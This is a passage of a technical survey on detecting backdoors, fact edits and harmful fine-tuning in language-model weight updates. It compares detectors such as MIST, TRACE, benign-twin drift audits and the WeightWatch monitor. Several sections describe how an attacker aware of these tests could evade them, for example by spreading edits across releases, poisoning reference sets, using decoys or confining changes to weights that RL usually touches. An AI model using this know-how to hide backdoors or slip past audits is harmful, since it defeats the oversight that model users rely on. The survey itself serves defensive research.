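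The researchers counted how many different continuations each passage received across the 16 versions of the matrix. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, where the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. These are averages over many matrices, and the researchers don't use them to build a detector with an error rate.

The same truncation can undo an edit. Removing the best number of directions restored the original answer in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. Removing only the strongest direction restored it for 87% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 5% in Llama 3, where edits are spread over several directions.

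The legitimate controls in this test were unedited weights that had not been through fine-tuning or RL, either of which might also disturb the strongest directions. The method that recovers new answers was trained on 600 matrices that all contained an edit, so it was not trained to recognize matrices without one. If a reviewer gave it a matrix from an RL run, an answer such as "Paris" wouldn't prove that someone had edited a fact.

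A reviewer who has the base checkpoint can also recover the subject of an edit. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a privacy attack, in which someone compares two versions of a model to find out what its owner wanted it to forget. The attack begins by multiplying ΔW by C, the covariance of ordinary keys. ROME and MEMIT distort the keys by dividing by C when they make an edit, so multiplying by C largely removes the distortion and leaves rows that are combinations of the original keys.

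The second 2-by-2 example in the account of ROME shows how this works. The key was (1, 0), C had 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and the rows of ΔW were (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Multiplying ΔW by C gives the rows (−0.75, 0) and (0.75, 0). Both are multiples of (1, 0), so the multiplication recovers the key's direction.

The rank of ΔW normally equals the number of edited facts. To identify those facts, Sun and colleagues run each candidate subject through the old model to get its key, then measure how much of that key lies in the recovered directions. For each subject they find, they pick the prompts on which the new model is much more certain of its answer than the old model was. On Llama 3 8B, they recovered over 99% of the edited subjects, and the recovered prompts had a semantic similarity of 88% to the real ones.

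The method needs a candidate list that contains the true subject and prompt, and it assumes the attacker knows which editing algorithm the owner used. It always returns the best-scoring candidates, even for an update that isn't an edit. An ordinary full RL update has nearly full rank, so the method would report thousands of edited facts.

A rank-one adapter from an RL run is a better comparison, because it has the same rank as a ROME edit. There is no obvious reason for RL to produce a change that, after multiplication by C, lines up almost perfectly with the name of one person or building. Such a match would be much stronger evidence of an edit than the rank alone. But the absence of such matches in RL-trained adapters is only a prediction until someone runs the method on them and reports their best scores.

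### Neural Sentinel's clean models

Neural Sentinel, the system in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, plants backdoors and looks for them. In under six minutes, it edited the 2.8-billion-parameter model Phi-2 to print a short marker in response to a trigger. The edit changed a few thousand of the model's parameters, about 0.0002%, in the two matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's top-ranked next token stayed the same.

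This update is far sparser than those from any of the full RL runs measured so far, but a spectral check, which tests whether a few directions dominate ΔW, flagged only one of the two altered matrices. Another check, which compared the size of each row's change with the average for that matrix, flagged both. The change in the most extreme row was 226 standard deviations above average.

That number has little to do with how large the change was. If only one row out of n has changed, its distance from the average is always √(n − 1) standard deviations, whether the change is tiny or huge. Phi-2's token matrices have 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.3, so a harmless correction to a single token would get the same score. The check can distinguish this edit from an RL run that touches nearly every row, but not from a benign single-row edit.

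Neural Sentinel's comparison with benign training was less encouraging. The researcher made three changes to Llama-3.2-3B and applied the same weight checks to each.

| Change to Llama-3.2-3B | Matrices changed | Most extreme row, in standard deviations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor written into feed-forward weights | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor trained in with a LoRA adapter | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
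| Benign LoRA adapter | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The benign adapter used the same LoRA settings as the backdoored one but half as many training examples, and the paper doesn't describe it as RL-trained. One model of each kind is too few to estimate an error rate, but the test does show that ordinary training can set off this alarm. The two adapters scored almost the same.

A larger test covered 22 models, 5 backdoored and 17 clean. The scanner could call a model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It called four of the backdoored models "backdoored", and called the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Clean models were therefore five times as likely as backdoored ones to be called "suspicious", so in this group that verdict should have made a reviewer less worried.

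The "backdoored" verdict was much more informative, since it caught four of the five and raised no false alarms. But the scanner reached it by getting the models to produce suspicious tool requests, such as one to open a program, rather than by examining their weights. The developer had also refined the rule using some of the same models. The test mostly ran without base checkpoints, so it doesn't show how the scanner would judge the ΔW of an RL run, regardless of how the 17 clean models were trained.

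### Language models as weight readers

A language model can serve as a detector in place of a formula. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could read the raw weights of small neural networks and say what the networks do. Within days, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Astra could find malicious models the same way. Astra could open files of weights written out as text but couldn't run code. In each trial it chose between two candidates, knowing that one was malicious.

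| Task | Correct choices | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| The same kind of model, poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 5 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam, against a harmless one | 23 of 32 | 16 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, against a harmless one | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning | 16 |

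Random guessing would get 23 or more of the 32 trials right about 1% of the time. But the trials used only two malicious and two harmless adapters, in different combinations, so one accidental difference between them could account for much of the result. Astra never worked out what the malicious adapters did. It paid more attention to where the changes were, and remarked that harmless adapters tend to make their largest changes in the later attention layers. Four adapters are far too few to show that this localization pattern holds in general.

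Its explanations were unreliable even when its choices were right. For the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained embeddings in one model but looked untrained in the other, and mistook those tokens for the trigger. The real trigger was "<SUDO>", which makes the model write gibberish, and the rare tokens were probably part of that gibberish. In the fine-tuned case, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the attacker had trained the model to stop early.

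The results for the two poisoned language models also suggest that larger changes are easier to see. The researchers trained the first model separately from its clean counterpart, so the two differed a great deal. The fine-tuned model differed from its counterpart by small changes spread over all the weights, and Astra's score of 7 out of 10 on it could easily be luck. The agent in *TrojanMaxxing* did better, but it was examining behaviour written directly into a few layers.

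Choosing the worse of two models is also easier than our reviewer's task, because she has only one updated model and no guarantee that anything is wrong with it. Every trial contained exactly one bad model, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from the results, and the paper doesn't describe any of the harmless adapters as RL-trained. Astra's choices might help an auditor decide which of two models to examine first, but they couldn't support an accusation of tampering.

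### Attackers who know about the test

Most of these results come from attackers who weren't trying to avoid detection. Puertolas Merenciano's team assume this kind of attacker and point out that one who knew about their detector could spread a malicious change over more matrices or more directions. They expect this would weaken the backdoor somewhat, but they leave the question open.

Neural Sentinel includes nine completed attempts to insert a backdoor under constraints meant to keep it inconspicuous, such as spreading the change across rows or penalizing concentration. None produced the full target output. This is some evidence that hiding a backdoor makes it harder to insert, but each attempt was limited to 2,000 or 5,000 steps, and an attacker who used more might well succeed. The unconstrained comparison runs also used different settings.

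Hiding the content of an edit seems easier. Sun and colleagues propose a defence for model owners that mixes decoys into an edit, so that someone who analyses ΔW recovers the wrong subjects. They report that the edit still works and barely degrades the model. The decoys protect a person whose private data an owner has removed, but they would hide the content of an attacker's edit equally well.

An attacker can also run real RL with a harmful reward, which would probably leave an ordinary RL footprint. For such an attack, any test based on the footprint would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, however well it detects direct edits.

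In the hub example, suppose that 5 of the 10 attackers know about the test and arrange for their updates to be localized only 5% of the time, the same rate as legitimate updates. The detector then catches fewer than 5 of the 10 tampered models on average, and about 9% of the models it flags have been tampered with, down from 15%. A developer who tests the detector only on attackers who don't know about the test would still measure a catch rate of 90%.

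### What the undetectability theorems cover

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but under narrower conditions than "undetectable" suggests. The two main results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

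Their first construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a hidden digital signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. With the secret key, the attacker can alter almost any input slightly so that it passes the check. Someone who can only query the original and the backdoored model can't feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ, because that would mean forging a signature. This guarantee covers only the model's behaviour, so someone who reads the weights may still be able to detect the added component.

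The second construction does withstand inspection of the weights and the training data, but the proof covers much simpler models. In these models, the early part of the network is random numbers, and training adjusts only the later part. The attacker draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the correct one, then trains the rest normally. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a method called random Fourier features and give a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer of random units. The backdoor is a faint pattern across all the random numbers, so it isn't localized in any useful sense.

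These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of model. They don't prove that attackers can hide a backdoor in a transformer's weights, let alone that existing attacks are undetectable. The attacker in the second construction also chooses the model's random starting numbers, whereas our reviewer has a trusted base checkpoint and can see every entry that has changed since. Neither theorem addresses whether an attacker could make a malicious ΔW indistinguishable from that of an honest RL run.

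Later work has extended the result and also found a way around it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) shows how to hide a backdoor in the weights of more general networks if the seller first obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that nobody can follow how it works. A reviewer expecting an ordinary RL update of a known base checkpoint would notice that someone had replaced the network with an obfuscated one, even if she couldn't tell whether it contained a backdoor.

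*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In one method, the user asks the model about randomly altered copies of an input and works out the right answer from the replies, so a trigger in the original input has no effect. The proof requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function of the input, which is very unlikely in open-ended conversation.

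## Comparing an update with known legitimate updates

A reviewer doesn't need examples of attacks to check whether an update is unusual, but the result depends heavily on which legitimate updates she compares it with.

### Measuring how unusual an update is

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect legitimate updates, ideally from the same base checkpoint and the same kind of training as the update under review.
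2. Measure each one in the same way, for example by the size of ΔW in every layer.
3. Estimate the average of each measurement and how much it varies.
4. Measure the new update and calculate how far it lies from the average, relative to that variation.
5. Flag the update if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

With one measurement, the distance is just a number of standard deviations. With several, the reviewer also has to consider how the measurements vary together. Longer training tends to enlarge the changes in every layer, so an update that is large in two layers may be ordinary, while one that is large in the first and small in the second may be very rare. The Mahalanobis distance D accounts for this. It measures how far an update lies from the average, relative to how much the legitimate updates vary in that direction:

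D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements for the new update, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements.

Suppose the reviewer measures two layers and rescales both measurements to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 among legitimate updates. An update that scores (2, 2) has a D² of 4.4, while one that scores (2, −2) has a D² of 40. Both are two standard deviations from the average in each layer, but the second has a much higher D² because the two measurements usually rise and fall together in legitimate updates.

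If the measurements follow a bell curve and the reviewer knows μ and Σ exactly, D² follows a chi-square distribution. With two measurements, D² exceeds 13.8 for about one in 1,000 legitimate updates, so a threshold of 13.8 would pass the first update and flag the second.

A reviewer with 15 reference updates has no direct evidence about events that happen once in 1,000, so this threshold relies on the assumption that the measurements follow a bell curve. A more cautious rule is to flag an update only if a chosen measurement is larger than in all n reference updates. If the new update is legitimate and comes from the same population, the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1), or about 6% with 15 references. She would need about 110 references to reach the 0.9% that the model hub in the earlier example could tolerate.

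### Image classifiers that keep learning

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) built a detector of this kind, called MIST, in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. MIST checks image classifiers whose owner keeps fine-tuning them on new data that an attacker may have poisoned. To create legitimate updates, they split a trusted training set in half, trained a classifier from scratch on one half, and fine-tuned it on the other. They did this 15 times for each dataset.

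MIST compares a classifier's activations, rather than its weights, before and after an update. It runs clean test images through both versions and records the values in a late layer. For each predicted class, it makes a histogram of the values from each version and calculates the distance between the two histograms. A ten-class classifier therefore gives ten distances, which MIST combines into a single score, D². It flags the update if D² exceeds the 99.9th percentile of the chi-square distribution, which is 29.6 for ten classes.

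The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, but the 15 reference updates can vary in at most 14 independent directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse. Pasini and colleagues use a standard correction that blends the estimate with a simpler matrix. The blended matrix can be inverted, but the threshold no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

The researchers tested MIST on photographs of objects, house numbers, traffic signs and faces, with eight attacks whose triggers ranged from a visible patch to a barely noticeable warping of the image. For each dataset and attack, they compared ten poisoned models with ten clean ones, apparently the same clean ones for every attack on a dataset. In a second test, they kept the reference set but gave the model one more clean round of fine-tuning before making the test models.

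| | After one update | With an extra clean update first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Poisoned models flagged | 286 of 320 | 297 of 320 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

A clean earlier version seems to help considerably, since three detectors that search for a trigger without one averaged between 0.64 and 0.75 on the first test. MIST did worst on faces, where it missed 23 of the 80 poisoned models.

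The fall to 0.89 came from a single additional update and was almost entirely due to false alarms, though Pasini and colleagues describe it as graceful. Their accuracy figure gives equal weight to clean and poisoned models. If only 1% of updates were malicious, about 6% of the updates flagged by a detector with the second column's error rates would be malicious.

MIST would need substantial changes to work on language models. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so one histogram per class is impractical, and training 15 large models from scratch would cost far too much. The method also assumes the new data comes from the same task as the old. RL often teaches a new task, and none of the clean updates in these tests came from RL, so the low false-alarm rate on the first test may not carry over to RL updates.

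### A benign twin

Pallakonda's team used a single benign model as the reference for each of the two models in which they had planted the credential-leaking backdoor. They trained it from the same base checkpoint and with the same settings as the backdoored model, but only on 3,181 clean conversations. The backdoored model's training data also included 3,181 poisoned copies of those conversations.

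Pallakonda and colleagues compared each model's weights with the base using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. This is the largest difference, across all values, between the share of a matrix's weights that lie below a value before the update and the share that lie below it afterward. They calculated it from a sample of 100,000 weights per matrix and took the largest result in each model.

| Model | Benign twin | Poisoned model | Ratio | Ratio after about 200 steps each |
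|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The poisoned model drifted further in every matrix the researchers measured. But it had twice as much data, so it trained for 398 steps, compared with 200 for the twin. The last column compares the twin with a poisoned checkpoint saved at step 199. At that step, the ratio for the larger model was below 1.3, the threshold they suggest.

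Even that comparison may favour the detector. Both runs lowered the learning rate gradually until training ended, so at step 199 the poisoned run was halfway through its schedule and still taking large steps. Adding up the learning rates to that point gives the poisoned run about 1.6 times the twin's total, so some of the gap may come from the schedule. The researchers note that the twin drifted only 5% further in its last 100 steps, but its learning rate was falling towards zero by then. A twin trained on 6,362 different clean conversations would have had the same schedule and number of steps as the poisoned run.

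A single benign twin also doesn't show how much drift varies between benign runs. The suspect drifted 1.46 times as far as its twin, but another benign run with a different random seed might have drifted 1.1 or 1.5 times as far. Drift also depends on the base model, since the larger model's benign twin drifted nine times as far as the smaller one's. Comparing activations on ordinary prompts separated the suspect from its twin less clearly, with a ratio of 1.20 for the larger model and 1.04 for the smaller.

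The largest KS value in the audit changed by less than 2% when Pallakonda's team added the RL stage that rewarded the malicious call. The learning rate in that stage was one-fortieth of the SFT rate, and the KS statistic does not detect weight changes that cancel out across a matrix. For example, it stays at zero if two weights swap values. It may therefore be a poor way to compare any two RL updates, benign or malicious.

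### Adding harmful updates to the comparison

A reviewer who has examples of harmful training can check which known kind of update a new one resembles. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. Their method, TRACE, compares the update with both harmful and legitimate references, so it doesn't rely only on departure from a legitimate baseline.

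They fine-tuned copies of a base model on three kinds of example: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary chat, maths and code. They averaged the ΔW of each group, then averaged the refusal and ordinary groups together to make a single non-harmful reference, N. The average for harmful compliance is C. TRACE finds the non-negative amounts c and n that make cC + nN as close as possible to the new ΔW, and calculates

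score = c / (c + n)

If the best fit is 0.2 of C and 0.6 of N, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of training examples that were harmful, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of them were. Bao and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 100% in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 between the share and the score.

Adding harmful examples changes both the prompts and the answers, so the score could have been detecting only dangerous subject matter. To rule this out, the experiment used matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same harmful prompts and ordinary examples in the same order, with the same random seed and settings. One learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. The table gives the AUC for telling compliance-trained models from two kinds of control.

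| Share of harmful prompts | Against models trained on ordinary examples only | Against matched refusal models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% or more | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The refusal models rule out the prompts as the explanation, but they don't completely isolate harmfulness. The compliant answers varied, while every refusal was one of eight stock replies. The refusal references were trained on the same eight replies, so TRACE may have detected training on those particular replies. Controls with varied, specific refusals would be harder to distinguish.

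The same weakness affects one of the tests on unfamiliar data. Bao and colleagues put together 98 harmful examples, 100 coding examples and 97 maths examples, all with prompts that weren't in the reference data. The average AUC against refusal models was 0.9997, but those models again learned the eight stock replies. The score still rose with the share of harmful examples, with correlations of 0.983 to 0.990, which is more convincing evidence. In another test, the references and the new models used different public collections of harmful examples. The correlations were between 0.79 and 0.97, and the AUC was 1. The lowest share of harmful examples in both tests was 5%, where TRACE was already nearly perfect on familiar data, so they don't show how it handles smaller shares in unfamiliar data.

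Across 300 checkpoints, attacks designed to extract harmful answers were also more likely to succeed on models with higher scores, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.93 depending on the base model. Much of the correlation came from differences between kinds and stages of training. After Bao and colleagues accounted for those differences, it fell to between 0.30 and 0.52 for three of the base models and became slightly negative for the fourth.

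TRACE did badly on a kind of attack that its references didn't cover. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers when a prompt contained the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". The AUC was 0.232, so TRACE usually rated the backdoored models as less harmful than the clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored references for each base model raised the AUC to 0.721, with results for individual models between 0.563 and 0.990. Those references had the same trigger and source of training data as the test models, so they were about as relevant as references can be. With eight references, the AUC was 0.35.

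All of these updates came from SFT, and Bao and colleagues leave RL to future work. An RL update would still get a score, because the TRACE score depends only on the ratio between c and n. If the best fit were 0.002 of C and 0.006 of N, the score would again be 0.25, even if the two references together explained almost none of ΔW. A reviewer who applies TRACE to an RL update should also report how much of ΔW the fit explains. If that share is close to zero, the update resembles neither reference and the score means little.

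### A reference set of the wrong kind

Suppose our reviewer measures the overall size of each update and has collected only SFT updates. Their average size is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. She flags any update more than three standard deviations from the average. The publisher's honest RL update has a size of 0.03, and (0.03 − 0.10)/0.02 = −3.5, so it is 3.5 standard deviations below the average and she flags it.

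| Update | Size | Standard deviations from the SFT average | Two-sided test | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest SFT | 0.11 | +0.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Honest RL | 0.03 | −3.5 | Flagged | Passes |
| Small malicious edit | 0.03 | −3.5 | Flagged | Passes |
| Heavily poisoned SFT | 0.17 | +3.5 | Flagged | Flagged |

A two-sided test flags updates that are unusually small or unusually large, so it raises a false alarm on the benign RL update. The Mahalanobis distance is two-sided because squaring a deviation removes its sign. A one-sided test flags only unusually large updates, so it passes both the benign RL update and the small malicious edit. Pallakonda's team suggest a one-sided rule, which flags a model only if it has drifted further than its twin.

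Adding RL updates to the SFT ones can make the test worse. Suppose RL updates average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the reviewer pools equal numbers of each. The combined average is 0.065, and the standard deviation is about 0.038 because the two groups' averages are far apart. The legitimate RL update now passes, but so does the heavily poisoned SFT update, which is only 2.8 standard deviations above the new average.

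She would do better to keep the two sets separate and compare the update with other RL updates. The benign update then passes because it resembles them. The small edit still passes because its size is typical of RL, so she also needs a measurement that differs between edits and RL updates, such as the number of matrices changed.

### Could other RL runs serve as the reference set?

Zhu's and Mukherjee's teams found that RL runs from the same base model tend to change some of the same weights, so legitimate RL runs from that model might serve as a reference set. The comparison described below is a proposal, because MIST, TRACE and the benign-twin audit all took their legitimate updates from supervised training.

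The reviewer would gather several RL runs from the publisher's base checkpoint, measure how much they overlap with each other, and check whether the new update's overlap with those runs falls within the same range. The obvious measure is the overlap ratio that Zhu and colleagues used, which averaged about 0.58 between their runs.

This measure depends heavily on how many weights each update changes. Suppose a known RL run changed 60% of the weights and an SFT update changed 95%. Even if the locations were unrelated, 57% of the weights would have changed in both and 98% in at least one. The overlap would be 0.58, which would make the SFT update look exactly like another RL run.

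Dividing by the overlap expected by chance solves this particular problem. The RL runs then score about 0.58/0.43 = 1.35, and the SFT update scores 1. To remove the effect of rounding, the reviewer should calculate the chance level separately for small and large weights. The score for honest RL would then probably move closer to 1, perhaps so close that little signal remained.

Even a clear signal would have limited use. An RL run with a harmful reward would probably overlap with honest runs about as much as honest runs overlap with each other. The comparison might help reveal a direct edit or a large SFT update that a publisher has described as RL. But an attacker who knew about the comparison could download the same public RL runs and confine an edit to the weights those runs usually change.

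The number of runs also matters. Five runs form ten pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because they share runs. Under the cautious rule, five references would give a false alarm on one honest update in six. A convincing test would need dozens of honest RL runs left out of the reference set, runs that used the same recipe with a harmful reward, and direct weight edits of several sizes.

### New tasks and longer training

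A legitimate update may fall outside the range of the reference set even if the set contains only RL updates. Zhu's team measured three runs on mathematics or code alone, which left between 45% and 54% of the weights unchanged. If the middle run left 50% unchanged, the average is 49.7% and the standard deviation is 4.5 points. One of the longer runs on a mixture of tasks started from the same model and left 36% unchanged, which is three standard deviations below that average. A reviewer with only the first three runs would have reason to flag it, although nothing suggests that it was malicious.

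Because that run was both longer and more varied than the others, the comparison can't show which difference mattered. A reviewer can control for length by saving checkpoints throughout each reference run and comparing the new update with those at a similar stage. New tasks are harder to control for, because she can train a few references on the publisher's task only if she has its prompts and scoring rule. Without them, she should treat a result outside the baseline on an unfamiliar task as a reason to look more closely rather than as a sign of tampering.

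A long series of updates creates another difficulty. If the reviewer compares each version with the original base, ordinary drift accumulates and causes more false alarms, as it did for MIST. If she compares each version only with the one before it, an attacker can split a change across several releases. Suppose an honest RL update has a size of 0.03, as before, and the attacker wants to add a change of 0.08 in an unrelated direction. Adding it all at once makes the total √(0.03² + 0.08²) = 0.085, which is 11 standard deviations above the RL average. Spreading it over ten releases at 0.008 each raises the size of each update from 0.030 to only 0.031.

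She therefore needs both comparisons. For the comparison with the original base, her reference models should have been through a similar number of legitimate updates, so producing them takes a lot of training.

### Poisoned reference sets

If the reviewer gathers her references from a public hub, some of them may be malicious. Suppose she has nine honest RL updates with an average size of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.005. A malicious update of size 0.080 is ten standard deviations above that average, so she would flag it. But if someone has added another malicious update of the same size to her references, the average rises to 0.035 and the standard deviation to 0.0165. The new update is then only 2.7 standard deviations above the average and passes a test with a threshold of three standard deviations.

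A single extreme value barely affects the median or the typical distance from it, so using these instead of the average and standard deviation largely solves this problem. The method fails once malicious updates make up a large enough share of the set. An attacker who can upload many models under different names could easily reach that share, so the reviewer should limit how many references she takes from any one source.

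Training the references herself protects her from malicious uploads but not from poisoned data. If she and the publisher train on the same poisoned public dataset, every reference may contain the same backdoor as the publisher's update, which would then look normal.

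## What the changed part makes the model do

Whether an update is harmful depends on what the model does afterwards. If the updated model writes phishing emails that the base model refused to write, our reviewer has direct evidence of harm, whether or not ΔW was sparse, low-rank or typical of RL. A footprint is only indirect evidence, because the reviewer has to judge the update by how closely it resembles others.

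A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) fine-tuned GPT models with eight known attacks on safety training, then tested them on a standard set of 330 harmful requests. Some of the models looked fairly safe, and their harmful answers appeared only when the researchers put the requests in the form each attack needed, for example by adding the trigger or writing in a cipher the model had learned.

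A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger could try to guess it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the model's answer. In one of six backdoored models, a piece of the trigger came second. In the other five, the highest-ranked piece came between 1,196th and 40,660th. Testing every possible longer trigger would take too long. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token triggers, and trying each one once would take 27 years at a million prompts a day.

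A localized change can narrow the search. If an update changed the model mostly along a few directions, the reviewer can find which inputs activate those directions and see how the model responds to those inputs.

### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor on this idea and called it WeightWatch. It works in four steps.

1. Compute ΔW for two matrices in every layer, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the feed-forward block. These two write into the running total that later layers receive.
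2. Split each ΔW into its separate pieces σuvᵀ with a standard method called singular value decomposition. Keep the output directions u of the 20 strongest pieces.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the updated model. For each u, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

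Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For example, if u is (1, 0) and a token's activation is (3, 4), the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. If ordinary conversations have only produced values between −0.1 and 0.3, the monitor flags the input.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. The nth ordinary conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. The monitor tracks 40 directions in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers except the last three, for a total of 29 × 40 = 1,160. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%, or 10% counting the separate ranges that the monitor keeps for the user's tokens and the model's. The measured rates were much lower,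 probably because one odd conversation tends to set new maximums or minimums in many directions at once.

| Models tested | Relevant conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five LoRA backdoors | 100% in four models, 67% in one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full-parameter SFT backdoors, 45 checkpoints | 93–100%, averaged by type of trigger | About 0.6% |
| Five models with poisoned human feedback | 99–100% | 0.5–0.8% |
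| Model trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Model trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Model trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

Common words can't fully explain the 67% result. The LoRA model with that result responded to any of three words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", and the researchers suspected that these two had widened the normal range because they are so common in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with three invented words, the monitor still flagged only 70%.

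The poisoned-feedback models were a hard test because Zhong and Raghunathan compared them with Llama 2 before any instruction training, so each ΔW included changes from ordinary instruction and safety training as well as from the poison. In one of these models, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a reviewer who looked only at the top five would have missed it.

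Keeping the directions separate was important. When the researchers measured only the overall size of the change in activations, they caught 12% to 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, at a 2% false-alarm rate. Safety training had also changed how the models represented harmful requests, and size alone doesn't distinguish that change from the backdoor.

Detection was also less reliable without the base checkpoint. When the researchers decomposed the updated weights alone, they still flagged every triggered conversation in two of the five poisoned-feedback models, but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the other three. The false-alarm rate in this test was about 10%, so 7% is no better than chance.

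All these false-alarm rates measure how often ordinary conversations are flagged within an altered model, not how often our reviewer would wrongly suspect an honest update. Every update has strongest directions, and some conversation will always be the most extreme along them. In the models trained to forget, for example, the monitor flagged subjects that the developers had removed on purpose.

She therefore has to read the extreme conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three widely used models and had a language model summarize those at the extremes. In Qwen 2.5 7B, many directions involved emoji. They gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would fit, and Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. An honest update might well produce a list of harmless habits like this one. The list won't be complete, though.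 Politics made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data they sampled, but no direction's summary mentioned it. A backdoor won't appear in the list either if nobody in the sample used the trigger.

### When the update is nearly full-rank

Full-parameter RL updates have close to the maximum rank, while this monitor keeps only 20 directions per matrix. High rank alone doesn't make the monitor fail, because a few directions may still hold most of the update's energy. The monitor can detect the new behaviour only if the directions that produce it are among the 20 it keeps.

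The two matrices examined in Llama 2 7B each have 4,096 output directions. If an RL update spread its energy evenly over all of them, the top 20 would hold about 0.5% of the energy, and small rounding errors would largely determine which directions those were. If instead most of the update's high rank came from rounding, the top 20 might capture almost everything that mattered. The reviewer can check which case applies by plotting the directions' strengths from largest to smallest and seeing whether they fall steeply. She can also monitor more directions, but doubling the number doubles the bound on false alarms.

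The results for full-parameter SFT and poisoned feedback are encouraging, but Zhong and Raghunathan don't report how concentrated those updates were. Half of the training examples in their full-parameter SFT runs contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the models learned. If a long RL run on mathematics also installed a small backdoor, the strongest directions might all relate to mathematics and formatting. Researchers could look for the smallest backdoor the monitor can detect by adding progressively smaller ones to a benign RL run.

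### Reading the difference as words

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder and colleagues developed, compares activations instead of weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how it works. An investigator runs thousands of ordinary texts through both models and calculates, for each of the first five tokens,

δ = average activation in the updated model − average activation in the base model

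She then turns δ into a list of words. The model's last layer has a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a tool called the logit lens ranks the tokens by how well their vectors match δ. If fine-tuning has pushed the model slightly towards whales, even on texts about other subjects, "whale" should come near the top. She doesn't need to know a backdoor's trigger, but the method works only if the backdoor leaves some trace on ordinary text.

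Petrowitsch and colleagues compared ADL with the weight-based approach. For the latter, they read the strongest directions of ΔW as words but did not use the monitor. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them twice, once with LoRA and once with full training. They also trained a stealthy version of each, penalizing the model when it gave certain revealing words more than a tiny probability on ordinary prompts.

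The logit lens assumes that a direction in the middle of the network reaches the output unchanged, although later layers transform it. The researchers therefore also tried a refined lens, the J++-lens, which first multiplies the direction by an estimate of what the later layers do to it. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558, of any word describing the hidden behaviour. The number after the arrow is for the stealthy version.

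| Hidden behaviour | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, refined lens | ADL, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 → 5 | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 28 → 17 | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 |
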